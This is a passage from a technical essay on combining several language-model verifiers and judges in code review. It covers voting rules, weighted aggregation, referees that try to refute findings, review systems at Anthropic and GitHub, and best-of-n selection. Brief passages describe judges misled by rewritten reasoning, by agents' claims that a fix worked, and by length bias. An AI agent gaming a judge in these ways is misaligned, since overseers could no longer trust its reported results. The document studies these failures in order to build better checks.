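Later replications found less benefit. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the scenario experiment in 1997 and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson and Thelin assigned ten students to each of three perspectives: user, designer and tester. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. If reviewers find the same defects from every perspective, giving them different perspectives is no better than giving them all the same instructions.

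Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) noted in *A Review of Software Inspections* that everyone agreed inspections find defects but that their economics remained unclear. Human reviewers differ in training and experience even when they share a checklist. Repeated runs of one model don't have those differences, so a procedure that makes them search differently could matter more for models than it did for people, though the experiments on people can't show whether it does.

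### When the lens does not fit

A verifier may approve a wrong answer when its assigned check does not apply. In an example from Lifshitz and colleagues, the verifier for unit conversions approved a wrong solution to a mathematics problem because the problem had no units, so there were no conversions to check. This does little harm when a judge ranks candidates by number of approvals, because a verifier that approves every candidate does not change the order. But when the verdict decides whether a single output passes, the approval can be mistaken for evidence that the output is correct. The verifier should be able to answer "not applicable", and the system should not count that as a pass.

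Using verifiers that don't suit the task also seems to reduce accuracy slightly. When Lifshitz and colleagues used all 20 verifiers instead of the chosen subset, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2 points on MMLU-Pro and by 0 to 4 points on GPQA, even though they ran roughly two to three times as many checks. Some of these small differences may be due to chance.

A narrow verifier can also report faults that aren't there. If its whole job is to find security problems, it may treat an empty report as a failure and report something harmless. The first version of Rajan's system, which used no language model, had a similar problem and flagged 14 of 28 correct pieces of code. Six of those false alarms came from missing exception handling, and three from treating the import of a standard Python module as dangerous. An earlier configuration had flagged 80% of the correct code, before Rajan lowered the severity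 of style complaints.

When faults are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of a verifier's findings. Suppose 20 of the shop's next 1,000 changes lack a permission check. A verifier told to look for missing permission checks catches 16 of them and raises false alarms on 49 of the other 980 changes, or 5%. Only about a quarter of its 65 findings are real. If ten verifiers each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound changes, and their false alarms are unrelated, together they flag about 40% of those changes.

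The instruction can reduce the pressure to find something by stating that most changes contain no fault of the given kind and that an empty report is acceptable. In one experiment in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, each request covered one section of a paper, one category of problem and one persona, and the model could answer that there was no issue. The requests produced more distinct criticisms, but 56.7% of the answers were "no issue". Those answers added nothing to the list, but they are still better than invented criticisms.

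Two verifiers can each do their own check correctly and still miss a fault that involves both of their areas. Suppose the shop fixes the refund change and now lets junior staff refund up to $100 without a manager. The permissions verifier confirms that the button enforces the limit. The money verifier confirms that the order's total goes up once for each refund. Neither catches that a junior employee can press the button five times and refund $500, because the limit applies to each refund separately.

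Adding a lens for every combination would soon take too many verifiers, since five lenses already make ten pairs. It takes fewer to keep one general verifier that reads the whole change with no assigned fault, and add lenses only for faults it has repeatedly missed. The general verifier may also miss the $500 refund, but it isn't instructed to look for something else.

The shop can test a specialized verifier before paying to run it on every change. It already has ten old functions with their permission checks deleted, and the general verifier missed the deletions in all five runs. The shop can give these functions to the permissions verifier, mixed with ten that still have their checks. If the verifier finds eight of the deletions and raises one false alarm, it is worth running on changes that let someone do something new, but not on changes such as a button's color.

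## Combining several reviewers' findings

Suppose the web shop now runs three verifiers on each change. Each returns its own list, and the shop needs a rule to decide which findings the author sees. The simplest rules count how many verifiers reported the same fault.

### Counting votes

Suppose three verifiers work independently, and each has a 60% chance of reporting a given real error and a 20% chance of making a given groundless complaint. If one report is enough to accept a finding, a real error is missed only when all three verifiers miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.4³ = 94%. However, the chance of accepting a given groundless complaint is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Requiring a majority lowers the chance of accepting a real error to 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% and a groundless complaint to 10%. Requiring all three to agree lowers these to 0.6³ = 22% and 1%.

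| Reports needed | Real errors, independent verifiers | Groundless complaints, independent verifiers | Real errors, correlation 0.4 | Groundless complaints, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 49% | 80% | 37% |
| Two of three | 65% | 10% | 63% | 14% |
| All three | 22% | 1% | 37% | 8% |

The last two columns use a simple model of shared errors. In 40% of cases the three verifiers share one decision on whether to report the item, and in the rest they decide independently. This gives a correlation of 0.4, about the average that Kohli measured.

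Correlation between verifiers' votes moves the results of every voting rule towards those of a single verifier, which confirms 60% of real errors and 20% of groundless complaints. The effect is largest for unanimity. If a change contains ten real errors and draws ten groundless complaints, three independent verifiers reach a precision of 86% by majority and 96% by unanimity. With a correlation of 0.4, precision is between 81% and 82% under both rules, but a majority confirms 63% of the real errors and unanimity only 37%.

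Whether to require one vote or two depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the same example with independent verifiers, accepting single reports finds 2.9 more errors and adds 3.8 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check of the code. If there are a hundred possible groundless complaints about the change instead of ten, accepting single reports still finds only 2.9 more errors but adds 38 false alarms, and developers will probably stop reading the comments.

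### Weighted votes

A count treats all verifiers as equally reliable, but a weighted vote can take their track records into account. If the verifiers are independent, each one that reports a finding multiplies the odds that it is real by the verifier's recall divided by its false alarm rate. For the verifiers above, that is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Each verifier that doesn't report it multiplies the odds by the chance of missing a real error divided by the chance of not raising a false alarm, or 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

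A better verifier, with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, multiplies the odds by 18 when it reports a fault and by about 0.105 when it doesn't. If it replaces one of the three and is the only one to report a fault, the combined factor is 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5. If only the two weaker verifiers report one, the factor is 3 × 3 × 0.105, or about 0.95. Starting from even odds, the first finding has an 82% chance of being real and the second 49%, but a majority vote would keep only the second.

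To use such weights, a team has to know each judge's error rates. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates them without an answer key. It typically starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and estimating how often each judge gives each wrong answer. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that judges err independently. If six of nine judges share a mistake, it treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and gives the other three less weight.

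In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested how much this method narrows the gap between the nine-judge panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. The method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench, and raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed about 11% of the gap, the best result of any method Kohli considered stable.

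Weighting judges by their measured accuracy did even less, adding 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three sets, because the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI the best judge was right 71.8% of the time and the worst 64.4%, so the best judge's vote counted only about 11% more than the worst's. The four best judges still had less combined weight than the five worst, so the weights could do little except break ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied. Weighting can matter more when some judges are much better than others, as in the example above.

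Kohli also tried weights from investment portfolio theory, which favor judges whose errors overlap little with those of the other judges. These weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, or about 1.4 points, but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

CARE, a method that Jitian Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has a more promising result. It models influences that affect several judges at once, and Kohli reports that it reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. That figure is a share of all errors, so it isn't directly comparable to Kohli's 11%, which is a share of the gap. A quarter fewer errors on MNLI would raise the panel's accuracy from 72% to 79% and close about a third of the gap. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other weighting methods but did not test it on the panel. CARE's best result may not carry over to these benchmarks, and no weighting could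 correct the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong.

### A fault with only one vote

When each verifier looks for a different kind of fault, a majority vote discards any fault that only one of them was looking for, such as the unprotected refund button. But the other verifiers' silence is almost no evidence that the permissions are correct. A verifier with a 2% chance of reporting a missing permission check will be silent 98% of the time when the check is missing and nearly 100% of the time when it is there. Its silence therefore multiplies the odds that the check is missing by about 0.98, but a majority vote counts it as a full vote against the finding.

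The two ways of improving a panel therefore conflict. Verifiers with different lenses miss different errors, but they are also less likely to confirm each other's real findings. A majority vote therefore discards more of the real errors they find as their lenses become more distinct.

Accepting every finding that only one reviewer reported is not good enough either. In the earlier example, only 16 of the permissions verifier's 65 findings were real. The usual remedy is to pool all the findings and then have separate runs try to refute each one.

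### Trying to refute each finding

A referee checking one finding has an easier job than the verifier that searched for it, because it knows which line to look at and what is supposed to go wrong there. For the refund button, it can log in as an employee without refund rights, press the button and see whether money moves. It can also search the rest of the code for a permission check that the first verifier missed.

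Suppose a referee reviews the pooled findings of the three independent verifiers and upholds 90% of the real errors and 20% of the groundless complaints. This leaves 0.94 × 0.9 = 84% of all real errors and 0.49 × 0.2 = 10% of all groundless complaints. A majority vote among the verifiers lets through the same share of complaints but finds only 65% of the errors. To match that recall, the referee has to uphold at least 69% of the real errors it reviews.

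Several referees can also vote on each finding. If three referees make mistakes independently of one another, a majority vote upholds 97% of real errors and 10% of groundless complaints. Of the permissions verifier's 65 findings, this would leave between 15 and 16 real errors and about five false alarms, raising precision from a quarter to three quarters. This avoids the earlier problem with lenses because every referee is asked about the same fault, so a vote against a finding means that the referee checked it and disagreed.

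The calculation gives too favourable a result if the referees share the first verifier's mistakes. If one run accepts a complaint, all of them may accept it, particularly when it comes with a convincing explanation. The rewritten reasoning in *Gaming the Judge* misled judges in much the same way, so it makes sense to give referees the claim, the line of code and any command that reproduces the fault, but not the explanation.

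A referee can also reject a real error because it cannot reproduce it, as may happen with faults that depend on timing. "Undecided" should be a possible verdict, and it is worth having a person review undecided findings about money or access. A referee cannot recover an error that every verifier missed, so the first stage has to search widely and tolerate false alarms, as in Nie and colleagues' two-step method for checking proofs.

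### Discussion instead of a vote

Verifiers could also read each other's findings and argue until they agree. Unlike in a vote, a verifier with a good argument can then win over the others. But much of the benefit that people attribute to debate may come just from having several opinions.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the effect of voting from that of debate. Across seven language benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gain usually credited to debate among models. Their mathematical model treats a debate as a series of random changes of opinion. Individual agents may move towards or away from the correct answer, but the probability they give it stays the same on average from one round to the next. This would fit the result in *ChatEval*, where discussion between two agents with identical roles brought no gain over a single judge.

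Discussion can still be useful under this model. Choi, Zhu and Li got better results when they biased the changes of opinion towards correct answers. In code review, the most practical way to do that is to bring in new evidence. If two verifiers disagree about whether a missing product will crash the app, opening the file that handles missing products is more useful than further argument. A referee with access to the repository can do that without any debate.

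### Search, vote and rank in Claude Code

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses pool-and-refute on its own pull requests, as Wang (2026) describes in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate security review also runs, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval.

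According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, each agent in the version for customers looks for a different class of issue, and a verification step checks the findings against the code's actual behavior. The system then removes duplicates and posts the rest as comments on the relevant lines. On the refund change, one agent could report the double counting and another the unprotected button, and both findings could be kept even if only one agent reported each.

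According to the documentation, the review sorts findings into important bugs, minor "nits" and bugs that predate the change. A team can adjust the rules in a file called REVIEW.md, for example by requiring claims about the code's behavior to cite a line of source, which keeps out guesses based on a function's name. By default the review looks for bugs that would break production and ignores missing test coverage. The shop might therefore have to add a rule before the review would report its refund test, which passes even with an empty function.

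The customer version does not block merges, unlike the Claude Code team's internal process. Its result is always marked neutral, even when the review crashes or times out. A customer that wants to block merges on important findings has to write its own check, which should also confirm that the review finished.

Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking, so precision may not have been above 99%. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Reviews produced findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, compared with 31% and 0.5 for changes under 50 lines.

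Those reviews took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. The price depends partly on how many findings need verification, so false alarms raise the price even when the referees catch them all.

By November the review was generally available, and developers could choose its effort level. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the lowest level shows only the most certain findings, and higher levels add less certain ones. A related command, which looks after a pull request until it merges, can also read comments from other companies' review bots and check each one against the code. This is a sensible way to add a second model, since paddo found that about a quarter of second-model findings were wrong.

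From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The review probably contributed, but the process also includes other layers such as tests, security review and gradual release, so the figures can't show how much of the fall came from voting on findings. Comparing the same search with and without the votes would give stronger evidence.

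According to paddo's summary, the team makes such comparisons by turning every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. These tests can't cover errors that nobody has noticed yet, but they give the team a reason to keep or remove each part of the panel. paddo admits to having no such tests, and so not knowing whether a second outside reviewer adds anything to the first.

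### More than 50 rounds in one night

Refuting individual findings does not determine when to stop reviewing, because an agent can keep making fixes and the verifiers can review each new version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request from the Claude Code team that went through more than 50 review rounds overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

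A loop like this can continue because reviews raise false alarms or because fixes introduce new bugs. If a review of a sound change makes at least one complaint 80% of the time, about half of all sound changes are still in the loop after three rounds. If each round of fixes adds as many errors as it removes, reviews will keep finding real problems and the code will never improve. paddo describes a large change to refund code that went through round after round of review, with each review finding more bugs. Many were real, but the previous round's fixes may have introduced some of them.

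The Claude Code team now has the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. This is a reasonable response to both causes, because a change that still has serious findings after three attempts may have a design flaw that small fixes can't remove. The remaining findings may still be correct, so they should stay open until someone has dealt with them.

Teams can also limit what later rounds report. Anthropic's documentation suggests suppressing new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not reach a seventh round over style. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, collapses and then hides later findings unrelated to the author's recent changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). This saves time but may hide an old error that the first review missed by chance and a later one caught.

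### Votes and referees at GitHub

GitHub uses both voting and referees, at different prices. In late 2026 it rebuilt Copilot's code review to use several independent reviewers per change. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how the three tiers performed in GitHub's own tests.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
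| How findings are combined | Vote | Referee | Referee |
| Precision | Below 75% | 75% | Below 75% |
| Estimated recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

In Lite, Copilot groups reports of the same issue and posts a comment if enough of the four reviewers agree. With four independent verifiers of the kind in the first example, requiring two to agree finds 82% of real errors and lets through 18% of groundless complaints, while requiring three finds 48% and lets through 3%. If the system fails to recognize that two reports describe the same bug, it counts one vote for each and may drop both.

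A worked example from GitHub shows why the company uses a referee in the other tiers. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) describes the example in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. It is a change to Python code that caches product data. All three reviewers noticed that the code gave the cache's expiry time in seconds instead of milliseconds. Two noticed that renaming a product left the old name in the cache. One wrongly warned that a missing product would crash the app; a file outside the change already handled that case.

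With a threshold of one vote, the review has full recall but a precision of 67%. A threshold of two gives 100% on both measures, and a threshold of three misses the renaming bug, which cuts recall to 50%. Two works best here only because the finding that a single reviewer reported was false. In the refund change, the finding about the button also has only one vote but is true, and a threshold of two would remove it. A referee that opens the relevant files can reject the false finding and keep the true one. 송 reports that refereeing produced better findings than voting in GitHub's experiments, though it takes longer and costs more.

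The tiers are not a clean test of that claim, because Balanced differs from Lite in its reviewers as well as its rule. Its extra four points of recall may come from either difference. According to 송, Lite uses four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, while Balanced uses three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the referee. GitHub says in its own note that Balanced uses "three reviewer models", which could mean three different models or three runs of one, but the reviewers differ from Lite's in both cases.

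The figures for Max are even harder to compare with the rest, because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft but tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company. Recall is an estimate for all three, as nobody has a complete list of the errors in that much new code.

If the figures are taken at face value, each additional point of recall costs about 25 cents per review when moving from Lite to Balanced and $1.12 when moving from Balanced to Max. With about two findings per review and a precision below 75%, Max also makes at least one wrong comment for every two reviews, compared with one for about every four from Balanced. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a last look before merging, when a missed error would soon reach users, so developers have more reason to read a few wrong comments.

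Balanced has been GitHub's default since October, and in November GitHub added a setting that adjusts review depth to each pull request. GitHub developed the tiers with live experiments and a benchmark of representative pull requests, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes. For the web shop, Balanced would be a sensible starting point for the refund change. A change to a button's color could go through Lite, because losing a finding with only one vote would rarely matter for such a change.

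## Judges that choose among parallel attempts

The web shop could pay for more attempts at the work instead of more verifiers. For example, it could give the refund task to eight agents at once, each in its own copy of the repository, and have a judge pick one of the eight changes. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates.

A judge is only useful if the candidates differ. Sampling at a temperature above zero usually provides enough variety, but the agents can also run on different models, and Anthropic suggests having each one try a different approach. The judge then scores the candidates one by one, compares them in pairs, or ranks the whole list. Some systems also merge good parts of the losing candidates into the winner.

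### Having a right answer and finding it

Best-of-n selection succeeds when at least one candidate is right and the judge picks a right one:

chance of success = chance that some candidate is right × chance that the judge then picks a right one

More attempts increase coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is right, but they can also make the right one harder to find. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B attempt 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they chose final answers by majority vote or with reward models, the success rate of the most improved method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. For many of the newly covered problems, these methods failed to pick out the few correct answers from thousands of wrong ones.

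The same paper has a more famous result on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, but the benchmark's tests picked out the working patches. The web shop has no such tests for a new bug, so it could expect 56% only with a perfect judge.

Agents show a similar gap. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each of which made four attempts at each task, compared its own attempts in pairs and kept the winner. Averaged over the five models, one attempt solved 16.8% of the coding tasks, the models' choice among four solved 25.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 30.0%. For search tasks, the figures were 19.1%, 24.2% and 29.7%. The models achieved about 64% of the possible gain on coding and about half on search. Judging the same coding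 attempts three times hardly changed the results, so random variation in the verdicts is not the main cause of the gap.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an outside judge and report that it generally did worse than the models judging their own work. They suggest that models find their own solutions easier to evaluate. But the comparison is unfair to GPT-5, because it could reject an attempt even when there was only one, and in that case it rejected about two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's correct search attempts. The models judging their own work evidently had to accept a single attempt, since their scores with one attempt exactly equal their solve rates.

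Stronger agents leave less room for a judge to improve results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 for the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The three models fixed 76.1% on average, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, reached 78.2%. That is 1.4 points, or seven bugs, more than using Claude Opus 4.5 every time, and a difference that small could be luck.

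### Scores, pairs and ranked lists

The simplest method is to score each candidate separately, but candidates of similar quality often get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. To measure how useful the scores were, Landesberg calculated

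recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice)

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain.

Correlating a judge's scores with reference scores over all answers, a common way of validating a judge, would have missed this. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but much of that came from differences between prompts, since some prompts had four good answers and others four poor ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. A team testing a judge for best-of-n selection should therefore measure how often it picks the best candidate for a task.

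Comparing candidates directly can help. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Compared with scoring the answers, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers it had scored the same. The recovery figures were raised by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. Pairwise judging also did not always do better when the judge had to choose among four answers on a fixed budget.

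*OpenDeepThink* (2026) found a similar difference on 500 pairs of solutions, where direct comparison was right 86% of the time and separate scoring was right 59% of the time. Separate scoring failed mainly because the judge approved too many wrong solutions. Even with 14 separate verdicts per candidate, the top choice was correct for only 26% of the hard problems. Comparisons were less reliable in subjective domains.

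To turn many comparisons into a ranking, *OpenDeepThink* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives candidate i a strength sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the results. Beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, and the judge doesn't have to compare every possible pair.

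The methods differ widely in how much the judge has to read:

| Method | Judge calls for n candidates | Calls for 8 | Candidates read for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each one | n | 8 | 8 |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Knockout, each pair in both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 28 |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Every pair in both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 112 |

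The last column is usually the better guide to cost. As *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) points out, most of the tokens in a judge call come from the input, and a comparison has to include the records of two agent runs. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a judge to choose an agent's next action at every step. Tournaments proved too expensive, so the judge sees all the candidate actions in one list.

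Dividing the candidates into small groups is a compromise that can reduce the number of judge calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) needed 21 calls for its group tournaments, compared with 28 for comparing every pair. It used the results to train models to write long texts. Training on separate scores gave an average result of 39.0, training on all pairs 46.3, and training on group tournaments about six points more. This is only indirect evidence about choosing a finished output, because a training signal can be useful even if it often fails to identify the best candidate.

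The layout of a tournament also affects the result. Suppose one of eight candidates is right, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 86% of the time. In a knockout bracket, the right candidate has to win three comparisons, so it wins the tournament 0.86³ = 64% of the time. The judge could instead compare two candidates, compare the winner with a third, and continue until every candidate has been compared. This also takes seven comparisons, but a right candidate in the first pair has to win all seven, and its chance of doing so is only 35%. Averaged over all starting positions, the chance is 54%. Li and colleagues used such a chain, but with only four candidates, which lowers the chance by about two percentage points compared with a bracket.

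Choosing by score also gets harder as the number of wrong candidates grows. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the correct run from a set that also contained four to seven flawed ones than at telling it from a single flawed one. A drop would be expected if a judge's errors are unrelated. A judge that scores the right run above any given flawed run 86% of the time would then score it above all of five flawed runs only 47% of the time.

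Many judges also favor a candidate because of its position. *ArenaRL* (2026) has its judge compare each pair in both orders, which balances out a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of calls. A judge that ranks eight candidates in one list would have to rank several shuffled versions of it, because a single swap covers only two of the many possible orders.

Swapping the candidates' order doesn't correct a judge's bias toward length, because the longer candidate is longer in either position. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that reward models can learn to favor features such as response length. The web shop could test its judge for this bias by adding harmless comments to a faulty refund change and running the comparison again. If the change wins more often with the comments, the judge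 is rewarding length.

### More candidates, same precision

Now suppose the judge accepts or rejects each candidate, and the shop uses the first one it accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the judge's pass rate for right candidates and f its pass rate for wrong ones. A candidate is right and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The precision of the accepted candidates is therefore

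pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If 30% of candidates are right (p = 0.3) and the judge accepts 90% of right candidates (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), then out of 100 candidates it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Its precision is 27/41, or 66%. Precision stays at 66% when more candidates are drawn, and only the chance that the judge accepts at least one increases, from 41% with one candidate to 93% with five.

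The same formula in terms of odds shows what would help:

odds that an accepted candidate is right = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The shop can use a better agent, which raises p, or a better judge, which raises t/f. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula.

A second verdict helps only if it rejects wrong candidates that the first judge accepted. If the same judge repeats its verdicts, precision stays at 66%. A second judge with the same pass rates but unrelated errors would leave about 24 right candidates and three wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. A second judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the first might pass 95% of the right and 70% of the wrong candidates that the first accepted. That would leave about 26 right candidates and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of only 72%.

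Real judges can be much more lenient than the one in this example. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had six open models judge 492 database queries that the same models had written. Some judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.3, that would give a precision of about 42%. If two judges like these made unrelated errors, both would pass about 36% of the wrong queries. But even the best panels of two or three, which had to agree unanimously, passed somewhat under 60%. Panels of four or five were much stricter, but they also rejected more correct queries. The pass rates for wrong queries are uncertain because five of the six models solved almost every task, which left few wrong queries to judge.

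### When extra attempts do harm

The calculation so far assumes that every task is equally difficult. If some tasks are harder, precision falls as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half of the shop's tasks are easy, with 55% of attempts right, and the other half are hard, with 5% right. The average is still 30%, and the judge's pass rates are still 0.9 and 0.2. For each task, the shop keeps drawing candidates until the judge accepts one or the shop reaches the limit.

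| Limit on attempts per task | Right output | Wrong output | Nothing accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% | 66% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% | 38% | 63% |
| 5 | 49% | 37% | 14% | 57% |
| 10 | 51% | 45% | 3% | 53% |
| No limit | 52% | 48% | 0% | 52% |

The judge soon accepts a candidate for most of the easy tasks, and that candidate is usually correct. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where about four in five accepted candidates are wrong. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the shop should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free.

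Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks whose tests miss some errors. They counted a solution as accepted if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden set. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but was accepted because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

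Weaker models produced more of these falsely accepted solutions. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted solutions are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. For this reason, several models in the experiment could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts when accepting a wrong solution does harm. They used four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families and assumed that computing was free. When the harm from a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. When the harm was large enough, the best limit was zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model at all.

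These models are old, and the tasks are far simpler than an agent's work. The best limit also varied by model, because the share of wrong solutions rose slowly for some of them. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably have helped more than any change in the number of attempts.

### Thirty-three weak verifiers

Combining many verifiers can raise t/f. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver from 33 open models, some reward models and others ordinary models acting as judges. It turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

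Weaver needs very few labeled answers to estimate those accuracies, because it works them out mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Let verifier i pass right answers at rate tᵢ and wrong ones at rate fᵢ. If the verifiers' errors are unrelated, then

share that i passes = p·tᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ

share that i and j both pass = p·tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢfⱼ

Weaver can measure the left-hand sides without knowing which answers are right, and it estimates p from labels for about 1% of the questions. With 33 verifiers, there are 33 equations of the first form and 528 of the second, but only 66 unknown pass rates. Weaver finds the rates that best fit these equations and uses them to calculate how likely each candidate is to be right.

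In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time and its most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver achieved 82% of the possible gain over the first answer. The method of Lifshitz and colleagues, which uses verifiers with different instructions, reached 71.6% in the same test.

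Weighting explains only part of Weaver's advantage. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 69.1%, but it used a different set of verifiers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues took a plain average of the same verifiers Weaver used, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher.

Even that gain is much larger than the one Kohli got from weighting nine judges of similar accuracy, probably because Weaver's verifiers varied more, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart.

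Weaver still depends on the assumption that its verifiers' errors are unrelated. The gains shrank as the experimenters increased the number of verifiers from one to 15. They attribute this to shared biases on hard questions. One variant also groups questions by the share of their candidate answers that are correct, which a team couldn't do for new questions without already knowing the answers.

Weaver also performs poorly when right answers are rare, as on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because a judge's precision falls with the share of candidates that are right. By the precision formula, if only 1% of candidates are right, a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has a precision of 4%. To reach 50%, it would have to be 99 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one.

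### Tests and a judge for code

Code allows a different combination, because one verifier can run it while another reads it. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained an agent that fixed 34.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt. They drew 26 patches for each bug, and for 64.4% of the bugs at least one patch was correct. They then compared three ways of choosing a patch:

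| Method of choosing | Bugs fixed | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 43.7% | 31% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests and judge together | 51.0% | 55% |

Using the tests and the judge together gave almost the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly helped on different bugs.

A separate agent wrote the new tests. Many of them either did not reproduce the bug or failed even with the correct fix. For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones, which left many patches tied. In rare cases, wrong patches passed a test that correct patches failed.

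The judge rarely produced ties, because it gave each patch a continuous score between 0 and 1. But it relied partly on the agent's own comments, which can mislead judges, as the experiments with rewritten reasoning showed. In one case it accepted a wrong patch while attending mostly to passages where the agent said the fix worked. Still, the agent's record evidently contains useful evidence as well as misleading claims, because the patches chosen by a judge that didn't see the record fixed only 37.6% of the bugs, compared with 42.8% when the judge saw both the patch and the record.

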